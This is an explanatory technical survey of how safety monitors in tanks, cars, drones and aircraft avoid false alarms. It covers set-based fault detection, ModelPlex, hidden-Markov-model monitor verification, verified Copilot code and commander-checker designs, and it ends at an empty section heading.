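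For a system whose state x changes linearly, with disturbances w from a set W and measurement errors from a set V, we can write

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + w_k, \qquad \hat X_{k+1} = A X_k \oplus W, \qquad \text{alarm if } y_{k+1} \notin C\hat X_{k+1} \oplus V$$

Here Xₖ is the set of states compatible with the readings up to step k, X̂ₖ₊₁ is the set predicted for the next step, and y is the measurement, Cx plus an error. ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. As long as the system is healthy and the bounds hold, the true state at step k is always in Xₖ, so no alarm sounds.

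Small faults can go undetected. Suppose the tank leaks 0.5 cm a minute. If the pump is delivering 3 cm a minute, the level rises too slowly for any healthy tank, and the monitor detects the leak within nine minutes even with the worst possible gauge errors. If the pump is delivering 3.5 cm a minute or more, the net rise is still within the healthy range, so the monitor never detects the leak.

Exact sets quickly become too complicated to compute, so programs replace them with simpler shapes that contain them. This can't cause a false alarm, because a larger set only makes the monitor accept more readings, but it can delay or prevent detection. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) compares several shapes on a simulated system with a slight fault. With the paper's own shape, a cross between ellipsoids and polytopes, the monitor detected the fault after 26.6 steps on average. With constrained zonotopes, a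 family of polytopes, it took 59.0 steps at two settings and missed the fault at a third. It also missed the fault with plain ellipsoids. Researchers are still studying which shapes to use. *ZETA* (2025) is a software library for this kind of estimation and diagnosis.

An engineer can also make a hidden fault visible by changing what the system does. In active fault diagnosis, the controller chooses inputs that drive the healthy and faulty predictions apart, which creates the gap between safe and dangerous states that the passive monitor lacked. *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) extends this method to a wider class of systems. For example, if the controller switches off the tank's pump for a while, a healthy tank keeps its level, while a leaking one loses 0.5 cm a minute whatever the pump was delivering before.

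### When the assumed bound is wrong

Both guarantees fail if the range sensor is off by 5 m instead of 2 m. At a true distance of 27 m, it may show 22 m, and the certain-danger rule brakes although the car could still have stopped. The sensor may also show 28 m when the true distance is 23 m, in which case the possible-danger rule does not trigger.

Many errors have no firm limit. The usual statistical model is the Gaussian, or bell curve, under which very large errors are rare but never impossible. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) notes that some fault-detection research assumes Gaussian noise and some assumes bounded noise, and it calls bounded noise the simplified assumption. A monitor for Gaussian noise can only use a threshold that allows some false alarms. According to *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation,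 and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a common threshold has a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) constructs sets of possible system parameters when noise has no limit, but these sets contain the true parameters only with high probability.

In practice, engineers often pick a bound by ignoring the largest errors. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (2016) reports an experiment with three model cars at a crossing, where a supervisor overrides two of the cars only when it calculates that this is necessary to avoid a collision. The paper sets its noise bounds "by ignoring long tails", with a bound of 25 cm for position. That is generous for cars travelling at 10 to 17 cm a second, but the paper still attributes a problem in its results to the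 rare large errors it had ignored.

A wider error bound is more likely to hold, but it makes the guarantee less useful. If the designer of the emergency brake allows for 5 m of error instead of 2 m, the worst-case impact speed under the certain-danger rule rises from 8 to 12.6 m/s.

Sometimes the readings show that an error bound is wrong, because no state is compatible with all of them. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) uses this when locating an object from its distances to several known points. Its simulations assume errors of at most 2 percent but include some larger ones. When no position fits all the readings, the program finds the smallest enlargement of the bounds that allows one to fit. Any enlargement above zero proves that some error exceeded its original bound.

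This check has two weaknesses. Readings can all be wrong in the same direction without contradicting each other, as with the sensor that always reads too far. And when no healthy state fits the readings, a fault detector also raises its alarm, so without further evidence nobody can tell whether the tank has a leak or the gauge is less accurate than specified on its data sheet.

### Departures from a verified model

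A monitor can be part of a system with a complete safety proof and still intervene needlessly. Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2014) describes a method for computer-controlled machines such as cars, trains and robots. An engineer first proves that a mathematical model of the machine and its controller is safe. ModelPlex then uses the model to derive monitors that check whether the real machine behaves as the model predicts. If it doesn't, the safety proof no longer applies, and a fail-safe controller takes over.

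Their running example is also a water tank. The controller chooses an inflow at least once every T minutes, and the proof shows that the tank never overflows if the inflow is at most (m − x)/T, where x is the current level and m the maximum. Three monitors protect this result:

- The controller monitor checks whether the chosen inflow respects the limit.
- The model monitor checks whether the level has changed as the model says, by exactly the inflow multiplied by the elapsed time.
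- The prediction monitor checks whether the tank will stay safe until the next decision even if the real flow deviates from the model by some bounded amount.

Suppose the tank holds at most 100 cm, the level is 50 cm and the inflow is 2 cm a minute. The model predicts a level of 52 cm after a minute, but a little water evaporates and the level is only 51.9 cm. The model monitor reports a departure and the fail-safe controller takes over, although the tank is about half empty and even further from overflowing than predicted. Judged as a warning of actual danger, the alarm is false, though it correctly reports a departure from the model.

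Mitsch and Platzer call exact models "safe but too conservative" and expect monitors based on them to fall back on the fail-safe controller rather often. They therefore build the expected errors into the model before proving it safe. Their improved tank model allows the gauge to be off by up to u, the clock to run slow, the pump to deliver somewhat more than requested, and water to drain away at any speed. The controller must then keep a reserve of u below the maximum level, much as the possible-danger rule brakes 2 m early. Evaporation no longer triggers an alarm, but a departure larger than the model allows still does, whether or not it is dangerous.

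Platzer argues in the lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* that monitoring the safety condition itself would be too late, because the system is already unsafe when that condition fails. A departure from the model comes earlier, and nothing proved about the model applies after it. The theorem guarantees that the system is still safe if every step passes the monitor. This protects against missed departures, but ruling out false alarms would require proving a different theorem.

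### Intervening only when necessary

Researchers in runtime enforcement state such a requirement explicitly. An enforcer is a monitor that sits between a program and its surroundings and corrects the program's behaviour by blocking actions or inserting new ones. In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) requires that an enforcer always succeed in enforcing the rule and that it be transparent, meaning that it leaves a well-behaved program's actions unchanged or replaces them with equivalent ones.

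For example, a rule might forbid a payment server from charging a customer twice for one order. An enforcer that blocks any second charge for the same order is transparent, because a server that never charges twice runs exactly as it would without the enforcer. If the enforcer also blocked every charge above a certain amount, it would still enforce the rule but would no longer be transparent. An enforcer that never intervenes is also transparent, just as a silent monitor never raises a false alarm.

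Cassar proves both properties for enforcers generated automatically from rules in a certain logical language. The proof is easier because the enforcer receives each action exactly and the rule refers only to those actions. If the rule is "the tank must not overflow", ModelPlex is not transparent, because it can replace a harmless decision after a harmless departure from its model.

In a car, the counterpart of transparency is a system that intervenes only when the driver can no longer avoid an accident. One of Ali's algorithms intervenes when it can guarantee that the driver can no longer keep the car on the road and under control. Nilsson and colleagues analyse a system for rear-end collisions that calculates separate threat numbers for braking, steering left and steering right. The braking number is the deceleration needed to avoid the collision divided by the maximum the car can achieve,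 and the steering numbers are similar. The system intervenes when all three numbers are at least 1.

Even with a perfect sensor, a monitor that waits until the last moment can act too late to prevent a collision. In the braking example, the threat number for braking reaches 1 at 25 m. Suppose the driver could also avoid the obstacle by moving 2 m sideways, and the car can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s². The manoeuvre takes about 0.8 seconds, so it works until the obstacle is roughly 16 m away. An alarm at 21 m would be false, because the driver could still have steered clear. But if automatic braking starts only at 16 m and the driver does nothing, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

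The list of possible escapes also has to be complete. Ali points out that a driver may be able to stay on the road by braking and steering together when neither is enough alone. The system in one of the thesis's papers therefore searches for combined manoeuvres and intervenes only if it can rule them out. The thesis also proposes including the driver's own limits in the model. The system can then intervene earlier without losing the guarantee, when this driver can no longer save the car but an automatic controller still can.

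The other vehicle's future movements are also uncertain. Nilsson and colleagues therefore divide all situations into three sets. In the safe set, the driver can avoid a collision whatever the other vehicle does, so any intervention is unnecessary. In the unsafe set, a collision will happen whatever the driver or the other vehicle does, so not intervening counts as a missed intervention. In the conflict set, the outcome depends on the other vehicle, so neither intervening nor staying silent counts as an error.

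The proof that the system never intervenes unnecessarily shows that the smallest threat number stays below 1 throughout the safe set. To account for sensor error, the proof enlarges the safe set by every error the sensor could make and repeats the calculation. The result holds in every modelled safe situation if the measured distance along the road is off by at most 0.25 m. The proof assumes that the vehicles don't rotate relative to each other, which is reasonable on a motorway. It also limits both vehicles to the accelerations of normal driving, so an emergency swerve that only a skilled driver would attempt doesn't count as a possible escape.

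### Rewriting a condition to tolerate wrong detections

A camera system can also report an obstacle that isn't there, an error that cannot be bounded in metres. But if a decision depends on many detections, a designer can reduce the effect of individual mistakes. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) proposes doing this by rewriting the conditions under which an automated vehicle starts a risky manoeuvre, such as swerving into the oncoming lane. In this setting, a false positive is a manoeuvre that the vehicle starts without cause.

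In their example, the vehicle divides the road ahead into 15 cells, and a classifier decides whether each cell contains a flat obstacle. It recognises an occupied cell with probability 0.85 and wrongly reports an empty one as occupied with probability 0.2. The original condition is "at least one cell contains an obstacle". On an empty road, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96.5 percent.

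Suppose every relevant obstacle covers exactly six cells. Then "at least one occupied cell" and "at least six occupied cells" are both true or both false in the real world, and so is every version in between. Fränzle and Hein call such conditions world-equivalent. They differ only when the classifier makes mistakes:

| Cells that must report an obstacle | False positives on an empty road | Detection of one real obstacle |
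|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 96.5% | over 99.9% |
| at least 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| at least 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| at least 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

A designer who can accept false positives in up to 20 percent of cases would choose five cells, because that version detects the most obstacles within the limit. Fränzle and Hein turn this choice into a general optimisation problem. Some combinations of occupied cells can never occur in reality, so the rewritten condition can be either true or false for them. A solver chooses these values to detect as many real cases as possible while keeping the false-positive rate below a given limit θ. If it finds no solution, no world-equivalent condition can meet the limit.

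Requiring more reports is not always safer. Before swerving, the vehicle must also establish that the oncoming lane is free, and the dangerous mistake in that check is to overlook a car. If the vehicle ignored oncoming traffic until six cells had reported it, it would swerve into danger more often. The solver therefore has to balance the two parts of the condition, because requiring more reports makes one safer and the other less safe.

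The false-alarm bound covers a single decision and depends on the classifier's error rates and on the assumption that errors in different cells are independent. Fränzle and Hein expect errors in neighbouring cells to be related in practice. In the extreme case where a shadow or glare affected all 15 cells alike, their classifications would all be right or all be wrong, and the false-positive rate would be 20 percent however many reports the vehicle required. The basic method also becomes impractical with many more than 20 cells, and a real vehicle needs far more than that. Fränzle and Hein outline a more compact version that exploits symmetries between cells, but they report no experimental results for it.

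## How is a monitor checked for false alarms before it is used?

A car drives along a road with dry and icy stretches and sometimes slides off. Its sensor reports "dry" on dry stretches and "icy" both on icy stretches and off the road. A monitor receives these readings and should raise an alarm when the car has probably left the road. Because the sensor can't distinguish an icy stretch from being off the road, some alarms will sound while the car is still on the road. But an engineer can still prove in advance that the monitor raises an alarm only when the readings make it likely enough that the car has left the road.

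With this toy example, van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, introduce a method for checking such monitors and for generating ones that pass the check. They assume that the engineer has a complete hidden Markov model of the car and its sensor, which is the kind of system that Kiefer and Sistla call a hidden Markov chain. The car starts on a dry stretch and then moves with these probabilities:

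| Current state | Reading | Next: dry road | Next: icy road | Next: off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry road | dry | 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| icy road | icy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| off the road | icy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The risk of a trace

Suppose the readings so far are dry, icy, icy. Three runs of the car could have produced this trace:

| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| dry road, icy road, icy road | 9/10 × 1/4 = 0.225 |
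| dry road, icy road, off the road | 9/10 × 1/4 = 0.225 |
| dry road, off the road, off the road | 1/10 × 1 = 0.1 |

These probabilities add up to 0.55, and the two runs that end off the road contribute 0.325. Given this trace, the car is therefore off the road with probability 0.325/0.55 = 13/22, or about 59 percent. Van der Maas and Junges call this number the risk of the trace. In general, each state s has a risk value r(s), here 1 off the road and 0 on it, and the risk of a trace τ is the average

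$$R(\tau) = \sum_{\pi} \mathbb{P}(\pi \mid \tau)\, r(\text{last state of } \pi)$$

over all runs π of the same length as τ. In the paper's benchmarks, r(s) is a quantity such as the probability of reaching a bad state within the next few steps, so an alarm can also warn of danger that lies ahead.

The reference standard is a risk threshold. The designer chooses a safe threshold λₛ and an unsafe threshold λᵤ, which may be equal or higher. A trace is safe if its risk is below λₛ and unsafe if its risk is above λᵤ. In between, the monitor may do either. The designer also fixes a horizon h, the length of the longest trace that the proof covers. The false alarms are then the traces in the set

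$$\{\tau : |\tau| \le h,\ R(\tau) < \lambda_s,\ \text{the monitor raises an alarm on } \tau\}$$

and the task is to prove that this set is empty. A monitor is correct if it also has no missed alarms, which means that it raises an alarm on every unsafe trace up to the horizon.

Let both thresholds be 0.25 and the horizon 3, and take a monitor that raises an alarm when the last two readings are both icy. The car can produce only four traces this short:

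| Trace | Risk | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 0 | no |
| dry, icy | 1/10 | no |
| dry, icy, dry | 0 | no |
| dry, icy, icy | 13/22 | yes |

This monitor is correct. On this road it would be correct for any horizon, because a dry reading shows that the car is on the road and each further icy reading raises the risk. After three icy readings in a row, the risk is 87 percent.

After the trace dry, icy, icy, the car is still on the road with probability 9/22. An alarm at that point is therefore needless about 41 percent of the time, meaning that the car is not in danger even though the risk meets the threshold. If a monitor never raises an alarm on a safe trace, the risk is at least λₛ whenever it raises one, so an alarm is needless with probability at most 1 − λₛ. At a threshold of 0.25, that limit is 75 percent, well above the 41 percent here. Raising λₛ to 1 would rule out needless alarms,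 but the monitor could then never raise an alarm on this road, because the car might still be on the ice after any trace.

The proof also depends on the probabilities in the model. Suppose better tyres lower the probability of sliding off to 1/100 from a dry stretch and 1/20 from an icy one, and the car reaches an icy stretch more often instead. The risk after dry, icy, icy is then about 12 percent, and the monitor's one alarm becomes false.

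### Searching for a false alarm

An engineer can check four traces by hand. One of the benchmarks has about 10²¹ traces, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than 30,000 years to check them all. Van der Maas and Junges turn the question into one that existing software can often answer without listing the traces. A worse monitor, which raises an alarm at every icy reading, illustrates how this works.

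The program first combines the model and the monitor into one system. Each state of this system is a pair, such as "the car is on ice and the monitor is raising an alarm".

The program then unrolls the system up to the horizon by copying every state once for each step, so that "on ice at step 2" and "on ice at step 3" become different states. After the last step, a run with an alarm moves to one of two end states, "danger" or "safe". The probability of "danger" is the risk value of the run's last state, scaled so that the largest possible value is 1. The program ignores runs without an alarm because they can't be false alarms.

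The risk of a trace is a conditional probability, whereas the search software works with the plain probability of reaching a state. The program removes the condition by letting the car start over whenever it produces a reading that doesn't match the trace. For dry, icy, icy, each attempt ends off the road with probability 0.325, ends on the road with probability 0.225, and starts over with probability 0.45. The probability that the car eventually ends off the road is

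$$0.325 + 0.45 \cdot 0.325 + 0.45^2 \cdot 0.325 + \dots = \frac{0.325}{1 - 0.45} = \frac{13}{22}$$

which is exactly the risk of the trace.

The program still has to find the right trace. At each step it chooses which reading to require next. This turns the system into a Markov decision process, a random system in which someone picks an action in every state. A policy is a rule for picking the actions. An unrestricted policy could require "dry" if the car is on ice and "icy" if it is off the road, which does not correspond to any single trace. Van der Maas and Junges therefore give all states at the same step the same colour, and allow only policies that pick the same action in all states of one colour. Each such policy describes one sequence of readings. An extra choice at the start sets the length of the sequence, so a single search covers every length up to the horizon.

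PAYNT, a tool that searches for policies in systems like this, then looks for one that reaches "safe" with probability above 1 − λₛ, or 0.75 in the example. For the monitor that raises an alarm at every icy reading, the trace "dry, icy" qualifies, because the car is still on the road with probability 0.9. This is a false alarm, and the engineer can see which readings cause it. For the monitor that raises an alarm only after two icy readings in a row, the highest probability is 9/22, which is below 0.75, so there are no false alarms. PAYNT uses exact arithmetic so that rounding errors can't change the answer.

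Searching for a trace with a high probability of "safe" avoids impossible false alarms, which a search for a low probability of "danger" could report. For example, the car can never produce dry, dry, icy, icy, because no dry stretch follows another in this model. If the program required these readings, the car would start over forever and reach both "safe" and "danger" with probability 0. A search for a low probability of "danger" would therefore report this trace as a false alarm, but a search for a high probability of "safe" skips it.

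### Why the check can take exponential time

Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking whether a monitor is correct is coNP-complete. An incorrect monitor misclassifies at least one trace, and anyone who has that trace can quickly confirm the mistake by running the monitor and computing the risk. For correct monitors, nobody knows of any evidence that is always as short and easy to check. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case. (The result measures the size of the problem by the number of steps in the horizon.)

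The proof uses the well-known problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "x or y" and "not x or y", can each be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Van der Maas and Junges build a model that picks one clause at random, without revealing it, and then produces a random reading, "true" or "false", for each variable. The hidden state records whether these values satisfy the chosen clause, and the final state is dangerous if they do.

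A trace shows the values but not the clause, so its risk is the fraction of all clauses that those values satisfy. If x and y are both true, both clauses above hold and the risk is 1. If x is true and y is false, only "x or y" holds and the risk is 1/2. If the unsafe threshold is just below 1, a monitor that never raises an alarm has a missed alarm exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause. A fast method for checking monitors would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and computer scientists have looked for a fast solution for decades without success.

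Ruling out false alarms alone is just as hard. One can reverse the model so that the final state is dangerous when the values violate the chosen clause. With m clauses and a safe threshold of 1/m, only traces with zero risk are safe. A monitor that raises an alarm at the end of every full trace can then raise a false alarm exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

### Generating a correct monitor

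The same check can also help generate a monitor. Only finitely many traces fit within the horizon, so there is always a correct monitor in the form of a finite automaton. This is a table that lists the next state for each current state and reading, and marks the states that raise an alarm. At run time the monitor only looks up entries in the table, which suits a small on-board computer.

Van der Maas and Junges generate the table with L*, a standard algorithm for learning automata. L* selects individual traces, and for each one the program computes the risk and assigns the label "alarm" or "no alarm", using a threshold between λₛ and λᵤ. L* then builds a candidate monitor from these labels. The program first tests the candidate on up to 200 random traces, since early candidates often contain mistakes that sampling finds quickly. If the candidate passes, the program runs the full search for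 false and missed alarms. If either check finds a misclassified trace, L* uses it to build a better candidate. The process stops only when the full search proves that no misclassified traces remain.

The following results are for finished monitors, with both thresholds at 0.3:

| Benchmark | Horizon | States in model | States in monitor | Traces in false-alarm check | Time to rule out false alarms | Time to rule out missed alarms |
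|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | 10 | 132 | 31 | 10²¹ | 6 s | 6 s |
| Evade | 9 | 385 | 288 | 10¹⁴ | 79 s | 80 s |
| Airport | 10 | 128 | 394 | 10¹³ | 470 s | 1,257 s |
| Icy driving | 25 | 3 | 2 | 10¹¹ | 1,246 s | at most 1 s |
| Snakes and ladders | 16 | 101 | 489 | 10¹⁰ | 4,854 s | 1,439 s |
| Hidden incentive | 10 | 397 | 257 | 10¹⁸ | 4,930 s | 1,226 s |

The missed-alarm check for Refuel covers even more traces, about 10²². But the number of traces doesn't reliably predict the difficulty, since Refuel has the most traces and takes the least time. A long horizon can make a check much slower even for a tiny model. Ruling out false alarms in the three-state icy-driving model takes at most a second for 10 steps but about 21 minutes for 25. If the sensor delivers ten readings a second, 25 steps cover only 2.5 seconds of driving. Van der Maas and Junges leave very long and unlimited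 traces to future work, and some of their attempts to generate a monitor ran out of time.

Finding a mistake is usually faster than proving that there is none. One test on the airport benchmark used an unfinished monitor with 203 states, taken from the middle of the learning process. Within 8 seconds, the search found a trace with a risk of only 8 percent on which this monitor raised an alarm. Ruling out false alarms for the finished monitor took almost 8 minutes.

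They also tested whether the exhaustive search is necessary by letting L* learn from random tests alone, with up to 100,000 samples per candidate. The resulting monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks, but none of the monitors had false alarms. Random testing was therefore enough to avoid false alarms on these benchmarks, although the exhaustive search was needed to confirm this.

A gap between the two thresholds also makes the monitors simpler. When van der Maas and Junges accepted either output for risks between 0.1 and 0.35, the monitors had one-fifth to one-half as many states.

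### Mistakes in the specification

Engineers also write monitor specifications by hand, and these can contain mistakes. The German Aerospace Center uses a specification language called Lola for monitors on its unmanned aircraft. A Lola specification takes streams of input, such as altitude readings, and defines new streams and alarms from them. In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues add two annotations to Lola. Engineers use "assume" to state a fact about the inputs and "assert" to state a property that the monitor's output must have. A solver then tries to prove that the assertions follow from the assumptions and the specification.

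Their example is a monitor that can trigger three emergency responses:

| Response | Condition |
|---|---|
| Brake on the runway | The aircraft is below 1 m and has not reached take-off speed by a certain point |
| Open the parachute | The aircraft is outside its permitted area and above 100 m |
| Climb and try the landing again | The aircraft is landing, is at 10 m or higher, and is too fast or its landing gear is not ready |

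The monitor should never trigger two responses at once, because opening a parachute during a landing approach, for example, would be dangerous. The engineer writes this requirement as an assertion. Braking can't coincide with the parachute or the climb, because it is triggered at different altitudes. But the monitor could trigger the parachute and the climb together if the aircraft tried to land outside its permitted area. The proof succeeds once the engineer adds the assumption that the aircraft never tries to land outside that area.

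The proof covers streams of any length. The solver checks the assertion at the beginning and end of a stream, and for the steps in between it shows that the assertion still holds if it held before, much as in k-induction. Any assertion the solver proves this way is true, but it may fail to prove some true assertions.

The start of a monitor's run needs a separate check because a specification may refer to earlier readings that don't exist yet. The example monitor treats the landing gear as ready only if the last five readings are all "ready", and it counts missing readings as "ready". If the default were "not ready", a monitor that restarted during a landing would order the aircraft to climb for its first four readings, even with the gear fully extended.

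In an earlier paper with the same title, Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer applied the annotations to specifications based on interviews with aviation experts. They found safety-critical errors of this kind, including wrong default values and faulty algorithms that produced unexpected patterns over time.

A proved assertion can guarantee that a monitor raises no false alarms. In the example, the solver proves without any assumptions that the monitor opens the parachute only above 100 m. The proof checks the monitor against a written rule about the altitude reading, so a faulty altimeter can still cause the parachute to open at 50 m. The proof also covers only the assertions the engineer thought of.

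The solver takes the assumptions as given. If the wind carries a landing aircraft across the boundary of its permitted area, the monitor may trigger the parachute and the climb together despite the proof. Baumeister and colleagues therefore also describe a way to check the assumptions during flight.

### Mistakes in the code

Even if the specification is right, the program that runs on the aircraft may not match it. Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers, translates specifications into C code, so a bug in the translator can create false alarms. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves, for each translated monitor, that the C code behaves exactly as the specification requires. The team finished the tool in just under a year, and proving the translator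 correct for every specification would have taken far more work.

One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on if the average is below 18 °C and off if it is above 21 °C. Before any measurements arrive, the thermostat fills in five values of 19.5 °C. The C program stores the five values in an array and overwrites the oldest one at each step.

To prove that the program matches its specification, the tool first checks that the array initially contains the same five values as the specification. It then assumes that the two match at an arbitrary moment, with any values, and shows that they still match one step later and that both switch the heating in the same cases. The program and the specification therefore agree however long they run. For the thermostat, the tool has to prove 5 statements for the first part and 44 for the second. Thirty of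 the 44 establish that the program never accesses memory outside the array.

While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot. For an input of zero, the function that returns the sign of a number gave 0 in the specification language but 1 in the C code. A monitor that used this function to detect positive speeds would have raised a false alarm while the vehicle was standing still. Other bugs led to invalid code or unsafe memory access. The Copilot developers have since fixed them.

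Scott and colleagues also applied the tool to more realistic monitors. One raises an alarm when a drone is too close to another aircraft or about to be. The tool took less than a second to prove the central statement, that the code raises this alarm in exactly the same cases as the specification. At NASA's Langley Research Center, the tool verified monitors that flew on drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. For these flights, the team used randomised tests rather than proofs to show that the monitors' time and memory use was bounded.

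The proofs still rely on other software. The tool examines the output of the Clang compiler with optimisation switched off. Users who install an optimised version have to trust that Clang preserves the program's behaviour. They also have to make sure that the code they write to respond to alarms doesn't overwrite the monitor's memory.

Decimal arithmetic is another weak point. By default the tool doesn't analyse what operations such as addition and division do to decimal numbers, and proves only that the specification and the code apply the same operations in the same order. Even with a proof, a rounding error could therefore push an average of exactly 21 °C slightly above the limit and turn the heating off. Harmless changes can also make a proof fail. For example, if the specification divides 150 by 255 at each step and the compiler calculates the result in advance, the tool may be unable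 to prove that the two are equivalent.

Code that is proved to match a flawed specification reproduces the flaw. For example, if the room is at 19.5 °C and the sensor mistakenly reports 38.2 °C once, the average jumps to 23.2 °C and the thermostat turns the heating off. The specification requires this, even though the room was never too warm.

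## Can a self-driving car be built so that its monitor never rejects a safe plan?

In a commander and checker design, one computer, the commander, plans what a vehicle will do, and a simpler, independent one, the checker, accepts or rejects each plan. The checker is the monitor, and a rejection is its alarm. Engineers can then concentrate their verification effort on the checker. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one based on the older, simpler 747.

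A checker for a self-driving car needs its own picture of the road, which may differ from the commander's. Mehmed and colleagues propose a way to stop such differences from causing false alarms, and they prove in a formal model that it works. They define a false alarm as the rejection of a plan from a fault-free commander, so their result depends on how the model defines a fault.

### How the checker comes to reject a safe plan

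Both computers use sensor data to calculate the free space, the area where the risk of a collision is low enough to drive. The commander then plans a trajectory, the path the car will follow next. If the trajectory lies entirely within the checker's free space, the checker passes it on to the steering and brakes. Otherwise it passes on nothing, and a backup system takes over.

The checker's software is deliberately simpler, so it represents obstacles more coarsely. Suppose a car 1.9 m wide approaches a gap of 2.8 m between two parked vans. The commander keeps a margin of 0.1 m from each van and plans a path 0.3 m to the left of the middle, which would leave 0.15 m between the car and the left van. The checker keeps a margin of 0.3 m, so it rejects the plan, although the car would not have hit the van.

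Margins are only one cause of false alarms. Mehmed and colleagues also mention differences between the two computers' sensors and algorithms, and clocks that are slightly out of sync. They consider false alarms quite likely unless the computers coordinate.

For the proof, they divide the system into three regions and assume that these fail independently, and only one at a time:

| Region | What it does | How it may fail |
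|---|---|---|
| Commander | processes sensor data, calculates free space, plans | in any way |
| Checker's perception | processes sensor data, calculates free space | by reporting any wrong free space |
| Checker's decision | compares the plan with the checker's free space | only by passing on nothing |

The last region is small, and Mehmed and colleagues assume that engineers can build it to ASIL D, the strictest safety level in the car industry's standard.

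### Planning inside both free spaces

The remedy is to send the checker's free space to the commander before it plans. The commander takes the intersection of the two free spaces, meaning the area that belongs to both, and plans only within it. Write C for the commander's free space, M for the checker's and T for the trajectory. Then

$$T \subseteq C \cap M \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \subseteq M$$

so the checker accepts the plan. At the parked vans, the commander moves its path to within 0.15 m of the middle, and the false alarm disappears at almost no cost.

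Even if the checker's perception is faulty, the exchange can't make a healthy commander drive into an obstacle the commander has detected. The intersection of their free spaces is never larger than the commander's own, so a wrong message from the checker can only remove space. If it removes too much, the car may have to drive less comfortably. In the paper's illustration, the intersection includes only the leftmost of four lanes, and the car moves there.

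The argument works only if the checker tests the plan against the same free space it sent. If it used newer sensor data instead, an obstacle's estimated edge might have moved by a few centimetres, and a plan that barely fitted before would fail. Mehmed and colleagues therefore assume an underlying computer system that coordinates the exchange in real time.

### A proof by comparison with an ideal car

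Mehmed and colleagues model the design in SAL, a language that describes systems as states and transitions and comes with tools for checking them. They use the computer scientist John Rushby's method of modeling an ideal system that never fails and a real one that may, then proving that both produce the same output under stated conditions.

The ideal car always follows the plan that a faultless commander would calculate from its own free space. In the first model of the real car, the commander can either produce the ideal plan at each step or produce any other plan and be marked as faulty. The checker's perception can likewise either produce the ideal free space or produce any other and be marked as faulty. The fault marks exist only for the proof, since a real component can't be relied on to report its own faults.

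The model represents free spaces and trajectories as abstract symbols, with no roads, obstacles or distances. The test of whether a trajectory fits a free space is also a placeholder. An unspecified function assigns one trajectory to each free space, and the checker accepts a plan only if it equals that trajectory. A real free space has room for many trajectories, but Mehmed and colleagues argue that the details of the test don't matter for the properties they study.

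The proofs use k-induction, a method for showing that a property P holds in every state a system can reach. It has two parts:

- Base case: P holds in every state that the system can reach in at most k − 1 steps from the start.
- Induction step: whenever P holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

With k = 1, k-induction is ordinary induction. A larger k can help when a system has unreachable states. For example, a machine cycles through states 0, 1 and 2, but its program also contains the unused sequence 3, 4, 5, and nothing leads to state 3. Ordinary induction can't prove that the machine never reaches state 5, because state 4 satisfies this property and the next state violates it. With k = 2, the proof still fails, because states 3 and 4 both satisfy the property and lead to state 5. With k = 3, the induction step succeeds, because no sequence of three states leads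 to state 5. The base case covers states 0, 1 and 2, which completes the proof.

An expert in SAL built the model and the proof in less than a month. A standard laptop checks the properties in seconds.

### From the first lemma to the last

The first main proof, for the design without the exchange, assumes that the commander and the checker's perception are not both faulty, and that the checker accepts the plan if neither is faulty. The second assumption amounts to assuming that there are no false alarms. Mehmed and colleagues call the assumptions "quite demanding" and hardly achievable without coordination.

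Under these assumptions, the car's output is always the ideal plan, no plan, or a faulty commander's plan that a healthy checker accepts. The researchers had not expected the last case and left it out at first. The tool then reported a counterexample, and they realised that a faulty commander can still produce an acceptable plan.

The lemma allows "no plan at all" in every situation, so a checker that rejected every plan would also satisfy it. The lemma limits which plans the car can carry out, but it does not rule out false alarms.

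The second proof adds the exchange to the model and drops the assumption that the checker accepts every healthy plan. Its conclusion is nearly the same. (As printed, this lemma seems to omit a case that the model allows, in which the checker's perception is faulty and a healthy commander finds another plan that the checker accepts. The final lemma includes it.)

The final lemma is the one about false alarms. If the commander is healthy, then one of the following is true:

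- The car follows the ideal plan.
- The checker's perception is faulty, and the car receives no plan.
- The checker's perception is faulty, and the car follows a different plan that the checker accepts.

So if the commander and the checker's perception are both healthy, the car always follows the ideal plan. But if the checker's perception is faulty, the car may receive no plan even though the commander works perfectly. The lemma does not rule out this case, which a driver would call a false alarm.

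Mehmed and colleagues list six scenarios. The formal model covers the first five, and they argue the sixth informally:

| Commander | Checker's perception | Checker's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | healthy | healthy | ideal plan |
| faulty, unsafe plan | healthy | healthy | no plan |
| faulty, but safe plan | healthy | healthy | a different plan |
| healthy | faulty, leaves no drivable space | healthy | no plan |
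| healthy | faulty, but leaves drivable space | healthy | a different plan |
| healthy | healthy | silent | no plan |

### A gap that only the commander would use

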